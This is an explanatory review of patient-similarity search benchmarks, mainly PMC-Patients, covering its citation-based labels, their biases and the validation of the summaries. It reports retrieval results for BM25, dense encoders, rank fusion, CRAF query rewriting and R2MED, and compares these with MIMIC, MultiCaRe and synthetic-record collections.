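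The man in C has the same disease as the elder brother and may resemble him more than the girl does. He gets no label because the rules follow citations for only one step, and the two reports share a source but don't cite each other. The girl is labelled similar to both brothers, even if B's authors had only one of them in mind. A citation between a report with five patients and one with four creates 20 similar pairs, so articles about several patients have a large influence on the labels.

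Authors may cite a report because its patient resembles theirs, to give background, or to credit a laboratory method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are therefore wrong and suggest that future versions could consider the sentence containing each citation.

The rules produced 3,113,505 patient-article labels and 293,316 patient-patient labels, an average of 18.6 articles and 1.76 patients per summary. The patient-patient total counts each pair twice, once from each patient's side, so there are about 147,000 different pairs. Many patients have no similar patient, while others have many.

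### Training and test patients

To turn the collection into a test, Zhao and colleagues set aside two random sets of 5,000 articles. Researchers adjust a search method's settings on the *development set* and measure the result on the *test set*. All the other patients serve both as training examples and as the pool searched for similar patients.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
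| Source articles | 131,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Queries for finding articles | 154,500 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Queries for finding patients | 94,600 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Patient labels with score 1 | 167,800 | 6,400 | 7,500 |
| Patient labels with score 2 | 89,500 | 0 | 0 |

The patient-to-patient retrieval test leaves out about half of the test patients because they have no labelled match among the 155,200 patients in the searchable collection. This biases the test towards diseases whose case reports cite one another. A patient with a previously undescribed condition would be an important test of such a system, but the collection contains no correct match for that patient.

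The zeros in the bottom row result from splitting the dataset by article. If one brother from report A is a test patient, so is the other, and neither is in the searchable collection. In the 2022 version of the dataset, a search could find the second brother. That made the test less realistic, because two patients in one article often share an author, a hospital and whole phrases, while a new patient in a clinic doesn't share an article with anyone in the collection. The change also means that the rules' distinction between similar and highly similar patients does not affect the final test of patient-to-patient retrieval.

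For patient-to-article retrieval, the collection consists of 11.7 million English-language PubMed articles that have a machine-readable title and abstract and carry the subject heading "Humans". The last condition excludes many recent or unindexed case reports, which probably explains why the average number of highly relevant articles per patient falls from 2.0 in the full dataset to 0.5 in the test. The exclusion is also useful because it reduces how often a search earns credit for finding the report the query came from. That report counts as highly relevant, but no such report would exist for a real new patient.

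### Which patients reach a journal

The average summary is 410 words, compared with 92 for the descriptions TREC gave its participants. Hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC run to well over 1,000. The patients in PMC-Patients include children and have a mean age of 43.4. Half are between 26 and 62, and 52.5% are male.

PMC-Patients covers a very wide range of diseases. The National Library of Medicine indexes articles with a standard vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), and 4,031 of its 4,933 disease headings (81.7%) occur at least once in the dataset. The true coverage is probably higher, because only about a quarter of the summaries come from articles with these headings. But a disease counts as covered even if only one patient has it, which is too few for a search meant to return several similar cases.

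Most of the frequent conditions in PMC-Patients are cancers. Lung tumours are the most common, though they account for less than 4% of patients. COVID-19 is second, which reflects how much doctors published about it in 2020 and 2021. High blood pressure affects more than 60% of the patients in MIMIC's hospital records but is not prominent in PMC-Patients. Many of the published patients must have had it too, but their doctors were writing about something else and had no reason to mention it, or the indexers had no reason to record it. A search for patients with both lung cancer and high blood pressure will therefore miss some who had both.

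Doctors write case reports about patients who can teach their colleagues something new. *Integrating case reports into systematic reviews* warns that authors can be tempted to report only extraordinary findings and under-report common ones. Suppose 100,000 people go to a doctor with the same symptom, 99,000 because of a common illness and 1,000 because of a rare one. If doctors publish one in 1,000 of the common cases and one in ten of the rare ones, the journals will contain 99 patients with the common illness and 100 with the rare one. A search of those journals will find the two illnesses about equally often, although the common one is 99 times as likely.

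The bias toward unusual cases was an advantage for the girl with the MYH9 mutation, since her doctors had presumably already considered the common explanations. It is less helpful for someone like the 15-year-old in one of TREC's narratives, who has pain in the lower right of her abdomen and a swollen appendix on ultrasound. Few journals would publish such a routine case unless it involved something unexpected, such as a tumour, so the closest matches in PMC-Patients are likely to be unusual cases of appendicitis. A doctor can allow for this, but a program that treats the results as typical patients would overestimate the risk of rare complications and order too many tests.

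The outcomes are selective as well. *The clinical case report*, a review of the genre, cites an analysis of *The Lancet* in which only 5% of case reports described a treatment that failed. In a study of 435 dental case reports, 99.1% had a clearly positive outcome. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* gives the example of a patient whose persistent hiccups stopped after the Heimlich manoeuvre, a treatment for choking. The report did not say how many other people with hiccups had received it, so readers cannot tell how often it works. If a treatment helps ten patients in 100 and doctors write up only those ten, a search that returns five of the reports will show five successes and no failures. A larger collection would not help, because the other 90 cases are not in the journals. Even when a patient recovers, *The value of case reports* notes, it may have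 been in spite of the treatment.

### Checking the summaries

To check the extraction, two senior medical students read 500 randomly chosen articles from the test set and marked the paragraphs that described each patient. They discussed their disagreements until they had a single agreed answer, which contained 604 patients. Zhao and colleagues compared the program's output with it, using the F1 score:

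F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's summaries that are correct, and recall is the share of the 604 patients that it extracted correctly. Only exact matches counted, so a summary with one extra paragraph was wrong. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.2%. If it had extracted 600 summaries, that score would require about 549 exact matches. The two students, each measured against the answer they later agreed on, scored 97.3%. Most of their errors came from placing a boundary slightly differently. The ages and genders were almost always right.

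An F1 of 91.2% is good enough for most uses, and many of the errors are probably summaries that are only a paragraph too long or too short. However, the program had already found at least one patient in each of the 500 articles, so the check could not detect case reports that the program had missed completely, for example because the section had an unusual title. Such omissions make the collection smaller but do not make the existing summaries less accurate.

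Some of the patients in PMC-Patients are animals. Of the 40,225 summaries from articles with subject headings, 461 (1.1%) lack the heading "Humans". Zhao and colleagues also read 100 summaries from articles without headings and found one animal. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about 5%. If it is 1% across the whole collection, about 1,700 of the patients are animals. Keeping only the summaries with the "Humans" heading would have removed them, but also three quarters of all patients, so the team published that smaller set separately. A doctor can easily recognise and skip a dog with a tumour, but a program that passes the results on without showing them to anyone needs its own filter.

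### Checking the labels

The labels were harder to check because there were no agreed answers to compare them with. For each of the 604 patients, the team used BM25 to find the five closest patients and the five closest articles, giving about 3,000 pairs of each kind. According to the 2022 version of the paper, one biomedical expert judged the pairs. For each pair of patients, the expert recorded whether they were similar in features, outcomes and exposures, and the number of similar aspects became a score from 0 to 3. For each patient-article pair, the expert recorded whether the article would help with diagnosis, tests or treatment.

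Pairs with a citation label scored significantly higher than pairs without one, and the expert considered almost all the labelled pairs similar or relevant. This is good evidence that a label usually indicates similar or relevant patients, but it is weaker than it appears because the expert saw only pairs that BM25 had ranked in the top five. The labelled patients in these pairs therefore shared many words as well as a citation. If an author cited a report for its laboratory method, the two patients probably had little in common, so BM25 would have ranked the second one far down and the expert would not have seen the mistaken label. One person's opinion is also less reliable than several people's, as the TREC physicians' disagreements showed.

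The check tested whether labelled pairs are truly similar. It did not measure how many similar pairs lack a label, and there are signs that many do. In the 2022 version, on average only 19% of the top five patients BM25 returned for a test query had a similarity label. Yet in the sample that the expert judged, only a small fraction of the top five were dissimilar, and the average pair was similar in 59% of the three aspects. Most of the unlabelled patients near the top must therefore have resembled the query in some way. Not all of them would have helped a doctor, because the standard was lenient. Two patients with different diseases could count as similar if both recovered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sparse labels may partly explain the low precision of article searches.

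Labels that depend on citations inevitably miss some similar patients. Two doctors who describe the same disease in the same month cannot easily cite each other, and a short report may cite only three of 50 earlier cases. If 1% of the searchable patients have a certain disease, about 1,550 patients share it, but the average test query has 2.7 labelled matches.

TREC's pools also leave relevant documents unjudged, but a physician at least reviewed the documents that the competing systems ranked highest. For PMC-Patients, nobody reviews a new search method's results before scoring it, and every unlabelled patient counts as a mistake. The 2,800 test queries make it possible to detect very small differences between methods, but adding queries does not reduce this error. If a search for patients similar to the elder brother ranks the man in report C first, it scores no better than if it had ranked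 an unrelated patient with a broken leg first.

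## How well search finds similar patients, 2023–2026

Zhao and colleagues tested keyword search, dense retrieval and a combination of the two on the 2,800 test patients of PMC-Patients. The table gives their main 2023 results for patient-to-patient retrieval, multiplied by 100.

| Method | MRR | Precision at 10 | nDCG@10 | Recall at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.9 | 4.7 | 18.3 | 69.7 |
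| MedCPT, ready-made | 13.7 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 60.2 |
| bge-base, ready-made | 16.2 | 3.8 | 13.0 | 68.9 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on PMC-Patients | 19.4 | 5.1 | 16.3 | 79.4 |
| BioLinkBERT, trained on PMC-Patients | 21.2 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 80.5 |
| Rank fusion | 27.8 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 85.1 |

The team used MedCPT, an encoder made for medical literature, and bge-base, an encoder made for general text, without further training. It fine-tuned PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, which had already learned from PubMed articles, on pairs of similar patients. Rank fusion, which merges the rankings of BM25 and the two fine-tuned encoders, beat each individual method on all four measures. Its nDCG@10 was about a third higher than BM25's.

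The fused search had a precision of 7% in the top ten, about a quarter of the highest possible score. That maximum was about 27% because test patients had an average of only 2.7 labelled matches each. On average, the search put 0.7 labelled patients in the top ten and ranked the other two lower. It ranked 85% of the labelled patients among the first 1,000, which is the top 0.6% of the collection, so the main remaining problem is to put them in a better order.

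A search would score close to the reported reciprocal rank of 27.8 if it put a match first for a quarter of the patients and found nothing useful for the rest. The score therefore doesn't show that the first match is usually third or fourth.

The 2023 fusion still ranks first for patient-to-patient retrieval on the official PMC-Patients leaderboard, ahead of SciMult, an encoder from the University of Illinois and Microsoft that scored 22.4. But the newest entry dates from October 2023, so the leaderboard doesn't include any later work.

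### Why keyword search held up

BM25 needs no training, yet it had a higher nDCG@10 than any single encoder. Zhao and colleagues were surprised by this and concluded that exact words matter a great deal in case reports. Published patients tend to have unusual diseases, and BM25 gives a lot of weight to rare words, such as the names of those diseases and of the genes and drugs involved. Two summaries that both contain "MYH9" can therefore score as similar even if they share few other words.

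BioLinkBERT put more labelled patients into the top ten than BM25, and many more into the first thousand, but BM25 tended to rank its first hit higher. Keyword search probably finds only the matches that share rare words with the query and ranks those near the top, while dense retrieval also finds patients whose doctors used different words but is worse at ordering them. This would also explain why fusion helped so much.

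The encoders also had two handicaps that better engineering could remove. They read only the first 512 tokens of a summary, while BM25 read all of it, including any diagnosis near the end. Their training was also probably too easy. Each encoder learned to pick out a query's match from the matches of other patients in the same small batch, 12 per graphics processor. If the batches were random, most of those other patients had very different illnesses, so the encoders got little practice at telling similar ones apart, such as two kidney diseases.

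MedCPT, the medical encoder, came last in the table despite being trained on PubMed searches. Those searches are usually much shorter than a patient summary, which may be why the training didn't carry over. MedCPT also did badly in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which tests retrieval for clinical questions that guidelines do not cover. Its nDCG@10 there was 34.8, compared with 67.3 for BM25 and 75.9 for BGE-large, so a good general-purpose encoder can beat keyword search on medical text.

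Zhao and colleagues also tried using the citation labels directly. They used BM25 to find the query's nearest neighbours in the collection, then returned the patients labelled as similar to those neighbours. This method scored only 4.8. One reason may be that it returns the nearest neighbour, which is often the best answer, only if a label links it to another neighbour.

### Training a language model to rewrite the query

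Newer encoders used alone score almost as high as the 2023 fusion. *CRAF*, by Lin, Jiang and colleagues at Xiamen University (2026), reports an nDCG@10 of 23.8 for GTE, a general-purpose encoder, and 24.0 for ReasonIR, one trained for questions that require reasoning. To improve such encoders without retraining them, the team built the CRAF system, in which a language model rewrites the patient summary and an ordinary search engine uses the new text as its query.

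In one example, the original summary begins with a 60-year-old woman who has high blood pressure and several neurological problems. The model is instructed to identify the main clinical question, keep every medical term and reorganise the case. Its version puts the main problem first, describing a 60-year-old woman with confirmed CADASIL, an inherited disease of the small blood vessels in the brain.

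A language model can do this without special training, but it has no way of knowing which rewrites help a search. Lin and colleagues therefore used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score each one receives. They took two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training worked as follows:

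1. The program picks a patient and a few comparison cases. These are either similar patients, according to the citation labels, or near misses. To find near misses, it looks in the MeSH tree of diseases for related conditions. For a common disease it takes up to five cases from the subtypes directly below it, and for a rare one it also looks at neighbouring diseases.
2. The model writes 16 versions of the query.
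3. The program measures how close each version is to the comparison cases. It compares the embeddings of the whole texts, and also of five separate parts: patient information, symptoms and signs, diagnostic findings, treatment and outcome.
4. Each version receives a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write versions that score above the average of the 16.

The reward is

reward = (c(new query) − c(original query)) / number of cases − 0.008 × drift

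For similar patients, c is 10 times the total similarity between the query and the comparison cases. For near misses, it is −10 times that similarity. Drift is how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and penalising it discourages strange text that happens to score well. Before the penalty, a rewrite that raises the similarity to one similar patient from 0.60 to 0.66 gains 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, and one that lowers the similarity to a near miss from 0.58 to 0.55 gains 10 × 0.03 = 0.3.

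Because the reward depends on similarity rather than rank, a rewrite can bring the query closer to the right patient but even closer to many wrong ones, who then rank higher. The near misses are meant to prevent this, but the program chooses them by disease heading alone, so some may be patients a doctor would find useful.

The table shows the nDCG@10 for patient-to-patient retrieval with different models rewriting the query. Qwen3-Embedding is a recent encoder.

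| Model that rewrites the query | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the training | 18.4 | 22.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.9 | 23.1 |
| o1-preview | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| CRAF, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.1 | 23.6 |
| CRAF, 8 billion parameters | 20.0 | 24.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter model made the encoder's results slightly worse without the training, but outperformed much larger commercial models with it. Those commercial models were reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison may differ with current ones.

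CRAF improves only slightly on the 2023 fusion. Its best score is 0.8 points above the fusion's 24.1, and its recall at 1,000 is slightly lower, at 84.4%. If the difference in score varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.25 (25 points), as in the TREC example, it would have to average about 0.9 points across 2,800 patients to be statistically significant. Lin and colleagues compared CRAF only with single search methods. The obvious next experiment is to fuse BM25 with one of the newer encoders, with or without rewriting, but they do not report one.

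Lin and colleagues' scores for patient-to-article retrieval look much better, but they are not comparable with those in the 2023 journal paper by Zhao and colleagues. BM25 has a reciprocal rank of 48.6 in Lin and colleagues' table and 18.7 in the journal paper. An earlier version of the journal paper gives 48.2, and its results for the ClinicalBERT encoder match Lin and colleagues' to the last digit. Lin and colleagues almost certainly used that version's smaller article collection, or at least copied some results obtained with it.

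The smaller collection contains 1.4 million articles instead of 11.7 million, and each is relevant to at least one patient. It always includes the report that the query patient comes from, which counts as a correct answer. BM25 can easily find that report, since its abstract usually describes the same patient in similar words. This would explain why BM25 does so well on the first hit in the smaller collection but finds only one relevant article among the first ten on average.

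Comparisons within the smaller collection are still fair. With Qwen3-Embedding, CRAF raised the nDCG@10 for articles from 24.4 to 28.7, about twice its gain for patients. Rewriting may help more with articles because research abstracts are written in a very different style from patients' stories, which already resemble each other.

### Searching without the diagnosis

A doctor who is still looking for a diagnosis can't include it in the query. *R2MED* (Li, Zhou and Liu, 2025) tests search in this situation. The query describes only how the patient presented, and another patient's case counts as relevant if it has the same diagnosis and supports the reasoning that leads to it.

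One query describes a five-year-old girl with a painful swelling of the lower jaw and a scan showing that bone has dissolved. According to hakari-bench's *NanoR2MED / NanoR2MEDPMCClinical*, which describes a reduced version of the test, one correct answer is a 33-year-old man with an ulcer near the anus and a hormone problem that makes him pass large amounts of dilute urine. Both patients presumably have Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which abnormal immune cells can damage the bones, the skin and the pituitary gland. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reasoning-intensive retrieval* for searches like this, where an inference connects the query and the document even though their texts may have little in common.

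R2MED has 876 queries in eight parts. Two parts test search for similar patients, and the other six test search for web pages, textbook passages and articles. Of the two patient parts, PMC-Clinical has 114 queries and 60,406 cases from PMC-Patients. IIYi-Clinical has 129 queries and 10,449 cases that a language model translated into English from a Chinese medical website.

To build PMC-Clinical, Li and colleagues started with 2,817 articles that each describe several patients. The language model GPT-4o selected 158 articles in which the patients clearly shared a diagnosis and had similar symptoms. It rewrote the first patient's story as a question, leaving out the diagnosis and the outcome. One to three other patients from the same article served as the initial correct answers.

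To find additional relevant cases, the team had OpenAI's o3 model write out the reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. They then ran three search programs, using the question, the diagnosis and the reasoning in turn as the query. GPT-4o scored the most frequently found cases from 0 to 10 on whether they had the same diagnosis and, separately, on whether they supported the reasoning. The team counted cases with at least 8 on both scales as relevant and removed doubtful ones from the test.

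The table shows nDCG@10 for a selection of methods, including the best for each column among those on the R2MED leaderboard.

| Search | Help from a language model | All eight parts | PMC-Clinical | IIYi-Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 15.1 | 21.7 | 12.0 |
| BM25 | o3-mini | 41.0 | 35.3 | 7.9 |
| GritLM-7B | None | 31.1 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | None | 31.4 | 39.9 | 14.8 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | o3-mini | 41.4 | 50.9 | 20.5 |
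| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Search-o1 with QwQ-32B | 37.3 | 36.6 | 26.5 |

On PMC-Clinical, where queries leave out the diagnosis, GritLM and NV-Embed score far higher than BM25. Both are encoders with about 7 billion parameters. BM25 still beats all five encoders with fewer than a billion parameters, so matching exact words helps against small encoders even without the diagnosis. BM25's strong results on PMC-Patients in 2023 were therefore not only due to having the diagnosis in the query.

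The language model helps the search by writing a fictional case. Li and colleagues asked it for a case similar to the query that would help with the diagnosis, then searched for real cases like the fictional one. If o3-mini guesses the disease correctly, the fictional case contains the disease's name and typical findings, which the search can match. Across six language models, the search worked better the more often the model named the right diagnosis. If the guess is wrong, the search will tend to return real patients with the wrong disease, which could mislead a doctor by making the guess look well supported.

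The invented cases made BM25 worse on IIYi-Clinical. The translated Chinese records may be worded differently from o3-mini's text, which would hurt BM25 because it matches exact words. The best encoder also differs between the two parts, so a hospital could not rely on a single published score to choose one for its own records.

Li and colleagues also tried *rerankers*, slower models that read the query and each candidate together and then reorder the candidates. On average over the eight parts, three such models improved the results of weak searches such as BM25. None improved the results of NV-Embed-v2, and some made them worse, particularly with 100 candidates instead of ten. This matters for PMC-Patients, where most of the matches are already in the first thousand results and only need a better order, which more recent rerankers may be able to provide.

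These scores are already dated, because all the language models on the leaderboard are from 2025 or earlier. If the scores depend mainly on the accuracy of the diagnosis, current models should do better. The best average in the paper is slightly higher, at 41.7, for a method that adds GPT-4o's invented text to the original query instead of replacing the query.

More recent results are available for hakari-bench's reduced version of PMC-Clinical, which keeps the 114 queries but only 10,000 of the cases. TheEHR search task is easier with fewer wrong answers available, and BM25 scores 39.3, nearly twice its result on the full collection. A small encoder scored 35.8 and a combination of the two scored 44.8, so matching by both words and meaning still helps when the query leaves out the diagnosis.

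### What the labels measure

A PMC-Patients query is the whole patient summary as the journal printed it, often including the final diagnosis, treatment and outcome. In the CRAF example, the woman's rewritten query included "confirmed CADASIL". The model had instructions to keep the original terms, so the diagnosis was probably in her summary too. A search can then find other patients with CADASIL mostly by matching that word. This suits a doctor who knows the diagnosis and wants to see how others treated it, but the published scores are probably too optimistic for a doctor who doesn't know what the patient has. The query for the girl with the MYH9 mutation was more realistic because it contained only symptoms, test results and family history.

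In *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026) criticise PMC-Patients for treating every citation between case reports as a link between similar patients. In one of their examples, a report on a tumour of misplaced pituitary tissue cites a report on testicular cancer because both describe using ChatGPT to write case reports. This pair comes from a later extension of the collection, since ChatGPT did not exist when Zhao and colleagues collected their articles in January 2022, but it shows that the rule can link patients with unrelated conditions.

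It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. Shmueli and colleagues used language models to search 121,831 pairs of reports linked by a citation for medical images that matched in type of scan, part of the body and kind of abnormality. They found at least one match in 39.7% of the pairs. Two reviewers checked a sample of the matches and found that 90% were correct. The other pairs are not necessarily mistakes, because two similar patients may have had different scans, or none that the journal printed. The team also published a short explanation of each citation, written by a language model. They checked 25 of these and found 22 accurate. Researchers could use these explanations to remove mistaken labels from PMC-Patients, but not to add missing ones.

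Missing labels, which make good results count as errors, are probably the bigger problem. The fused search returned an average of 0.7 labelled patients in its top ten, but the expert's check of the labels suggests that some of the other nine or so may have been just as useful. The scores therefore underestimate, by an unknown amount, how many good cases a doctor would see.

Missing labels may affect some methods more than others, which would make the ranking of methods less reliable. Doctors who write a case report usually look for earlier cases by typing the name of the disease and its main features into a database such as PubMed, so they are more likely to find and cite reports that use the same words. The labels would then favour keyword search over a method that recognises the same illness under a different name. This is an inference that no study cited here has tested. The labels may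 also favour encoders. BioLinkBERT, the best of those trained in 2023, had learned from citation links between articles before it was trained on patient data, so it may be partly predicting which articles cite each other.

R2MED avoids several of these problems. Its queries leave out the diagnosis, its definition of relevance does not depend on citations, and it includes relevant cases that no author had linked to the query. But its initial correct answers come from the same article as the query, and Zhao and colleagues excluded such matches from their final test of patient-to-patient retrieval. GPT-4o's rewriting removes some, but probably not all, of the wording shared by patients from the same article.

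R2MED also depends heavily on the judgment of language models. GPT-4o wrote the questions, graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested. The reasoning that guided the grading came from o3, and a closely related model, o3-mini, heads the leaderboard. A model may score higher when related models decide what counts as correct, although nobody has measured this effect on R2MED.

A medically trained PhD student read all the new questions and about 2,500 documents that GPT-4o had accepted, and a medical expert made the final decision on those the student flagged. They removed fewer than 10% of the questions in each part. The review criteria covered only accepted documents, so the review probably didn't catch useful cases that GPT-4o had wrongly rejected. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their three search programs may have missed some relevant cases.

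PMC-Clinical has only 114 questions, too few to distinguish methods with similar scores. Under the same assumption about variation as before, two methods must differ by about 4.6 points for the difference to be significant. NV-Embed-v2's 11-point gain from o3-mini is well above that, but its 2.8-point lead over GritLM is not. Because relevance in both case-retrieval parts depends on the diagnosis, neither part tests whether a search can find patients who had already tried the same drugs, as the doctors of the man with melanoma needed to do.

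## Other collections of patient summaries

Journals rarely publish routine cases, so finding ordinary patients requires hospital notes. The best-known public source of these notes is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Discharge summaries from one hospital

*MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 patients who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. It combines roughly hourly measurements, such as heart rate, with test results, drugs and notes. The notes include about 60,000 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital.

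Its successor, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), is much larger, with 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports. According to the MIMIC documentation, these newer notes come from the hospital-wide record system, so Zhao and colleagues' description of MIMIC as containing only intensive care patients is true only of the older notes. The newer notes are therefore closer to a general hospital's caseload, although they still come from a single hospital and include no children. The patients' mean age is 58.7, about 15 years higher than in PMC-Patients.

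US privacy rules list 18 types of identifier, including names, addresses and dates. The MIMIC-III team removed these from the structured data and used dictionaries and text patterns to find them in the notes. It also moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, so hospital stays appear to fall between 2100 and 2200. The intervals between one patient's events remain correct, but the dates don't show which of two patients came to hospital first. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old, so a program that matches patients by age has to correct these ages.

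MIMIC-IV-Note uses three underscores in place of any text that either a set of rules or a neural network flagged as identifying. In earlier work on radiology reports, this approach caught 99.9% of identifiers. A manual review of discharge summaries found none left.

MIMIC has no similarity labels, because discharge summaries don't cite other patients. Common diagnosis codes are a poor substitute. More than 60% of the patients have high blood pressure, so two picked at random would share that diagnosis over a third of the time. Rarer codes are more informative, but they give little information about how ill a patient was or what had already been tried. Having doctors judge the pairs would be slow. A typical MIMIC-IV discharge summary takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so judging 50 candidates for each of 100 patients would take about 500 hours.

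### Larger and mixed sets of published cases

Zhao's team has since extended PMC-Patients to 250,294 patients in version 2, about 50% more than the original, according to the *Dataset Card for PMC-Patients*. The team ran the same extraction program on the 2024 edition of PubMed Central, so the new version probably has the same kinds of error. Its CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence allows people to share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and keep the same terms.

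NCBI's *Open-Patients*, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, combines 180,142 descriptions from four sources:

- 167,034 patient summaries from the first version of PMC-Patients
- 12,893 questions about patients from the US medical licensing examination
- 125 invented patients from a later TREC competition on finding clinical trials
- the 90 patients from TREC's Clinical Decision Support track

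The mixture suits NCBI's purpose, which was to test how well language models extract medical facts and use them in calculations. It is less suitable for finding similar patients, because an examination question describes an invented patient and usually stops before the outcome. Each description has an identifier that shows its source, so a program can remove the examination questions. Open-Patients has a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but 93% of its text comes from a collection whose licence does not.

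MultiCaRe adds images to the case histories. *Dataset of clinical cases, images, image labels and captions* (Nievas Offidani and Delrieux, 2023) describes the first release, which has 96,428 cases. An update in February 2025 was slightly smaller because the team removed articles whose licences forbid adapted versions. The July 2025 release has more than 98,000 patients and 139,000 images, under a non-commercial licence (download page, *MultiCaRe*).

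*An Open-Source Clinical Case Dataset for Medical Image Classification* (Nievas Offidani, Roffet and colleagues, 2025) explains how the program connects pictures with patients. Journals often print several scans as one figure, so the program cuts the figure into pieces and splits the caption to match. It keeps the pieces only if their number equals the number of caption parts. A user can then search for lung cancer patients with a brain scan that shows metastases, for example. This is a filter, not a similarity search, and MultiCaRe has no labels for similar patients.

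The team checked 100 case reports and found no problems in 84. In 3% the program had merged several patients into one case, and in another 3% it had split one patient into several. In random samples, about 6% of the image labels based on captions were wrong, compared with 25% of those assigned by image-recognition models. A search that relies on the model-assigned labels would often return the wrong kind of scan.

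Other teams have reorganised the same literature. In *CaseReportCollective*, Zhang, Fong and colleagues used a language model to turn 85,961 case reports into structured records. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's page *Test Dataset* describes MultiClinSum-2, which pairs about 26,000 full cases with short summaries in each of 15 languages. Its makers built it to test automatic summarisation, but it could also be used to test whether a search matches a full case to its summary, or a Czech text to a Spanish one about the same patient.

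All of these collections draw on PubMed Central, so adding up their sizes would count many patients more than once.

### Cases turned into test questions

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedR-Bench, one of two smaller sets that test whether language models reason well about patients. Of its 1,453 cases, 957 ask for a diagnosis and 496 for a treatment. Rare diseases account for 656 of the cases. GPT-4o divided each report into a case summary, the doctors' reasoning and the result. Qiu and colleagues used only reports published after July 2024, so that the reports were unlikely to be in the training data of the models they tested. This is probably no longer true for current models.

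The best model, DeepSeek-R1, named the right diagnosis in 90% of cases when it had all the test results. When it had to choose the tests itself in a single round, it requested 44% of those the doctors had used, and its accuracy fell to 72%. A search engine has a similar problem early in a patient's illness, because the query does not yet include the most informative results.

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) started with 98,994 case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", as in "differential diagnosis", the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. The language model o4-mini rewrote these reports as questions and scored their quality. After a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked for mistakes, 14,489 cases remained. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them. They found no invented details in 98%, and in 92% they judged that the diagnosis was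 faithful to the article and that a reader could reasonably infer it.

Each question in MedCaseReasoning stops before the diagnosis, so the collection could supply realistic queries from the point of view of a doctor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. It would be a poor collection to search for treatments, because the questions leave out what happened next. Anyone who runs these queries against PMC-Patients also has to remove each query's source article from the results, since both collections may contain the same patient.

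### Patients who never existed

Synthetic records avoid most privacy restrictions. Synthea, a free program from the American non-profit MITRE, simulates people from birth to death. For each disease, a module sets out the possible steps and their probabilities, based on public health statistics and treatment guidelines. For example, a simulated woman might have a small chance of developing diabetes each year. If she does, the module simulates visits, blood tests and a prescription, and determines at random whether she has complications. The resulting records are mainly coded entries, with little of the prose a doctor would write.

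*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared about 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts with published figures for the state. The rate of bowel cancer screening was fairly close, at 63% in the simulation and 77% in the published figures. But only 0.7% of simulated patients died within 30 days of a flare-up of chronic lung disease, compared with 7% of real patients. No simulated patients had complications after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients. The simulation reproduced routine care more accurately than it reproduced deaths and complications, though later versions may have corrected these errors.

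Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2023) built Asclepius from real cases. In *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, they used GPT-3.5 to rewrite PMC-Patients summaries in the style of hospital notes, producing about 158,000 notes. They trained a language model on these notes and compared it with one trained on real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. GPT-4 and medical professionals rated the two models' answers about real notes as similar in quality. This is good evidence that the synthetic notes can teach a model to handle hospital language, but the comparison doesn't test whether each note describes its patient accurately.

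Synthetic patients are useful for testing software, but their outcomes are not evidence about real patients. If a doctor looks up 50 simulated patients who had a hip replacement and finds no complications, the result reflects only the probabilities in the module. Simulating more patients wouldn't change this, and the program can't reveal a link between two diseases that its designers didn't include. An Asclepius note is based on a report about a real patient, but a reader can't tell which details GPT-3.5 may have added, so a doctor should read the original report instead.

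### Moving a search from one collection to another

Zhao and colleagues put the average MIMIC-IV discharge summary at 1,480 words. Naemi and Sahafi (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, report an average of 1,602 words for a random sample of 30,000 notes. Both figures are more than three times the PMC-Patients average of 410. An encoder limited to 512 tokens can process about 380 words of ordinary English, which is most of an average PMC-Patients summary but about a quarter of an average discharge summary. Newer encoders accept longer texts but still compress each one into a single list of numbers.

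Common conditions also change how much a shared word counts toward a match. Suppose "hypertension" occurs in 5% of case summaries and 60% of discharge summaries. Under the BM25 formula given earlier, its weight is 2.9 in the first collection and −0.4 in the second, so sharing the word would slightly lower the match score among discharge summaries. Many search engines adjust the formula to keep weights above zero. BM25 adapts without training because it recalculates its weights for each collection. An encoder's parameters stay fixed after training, so one trained on case reports may still treat hypertension as a distinctive finding in discharge summaries.

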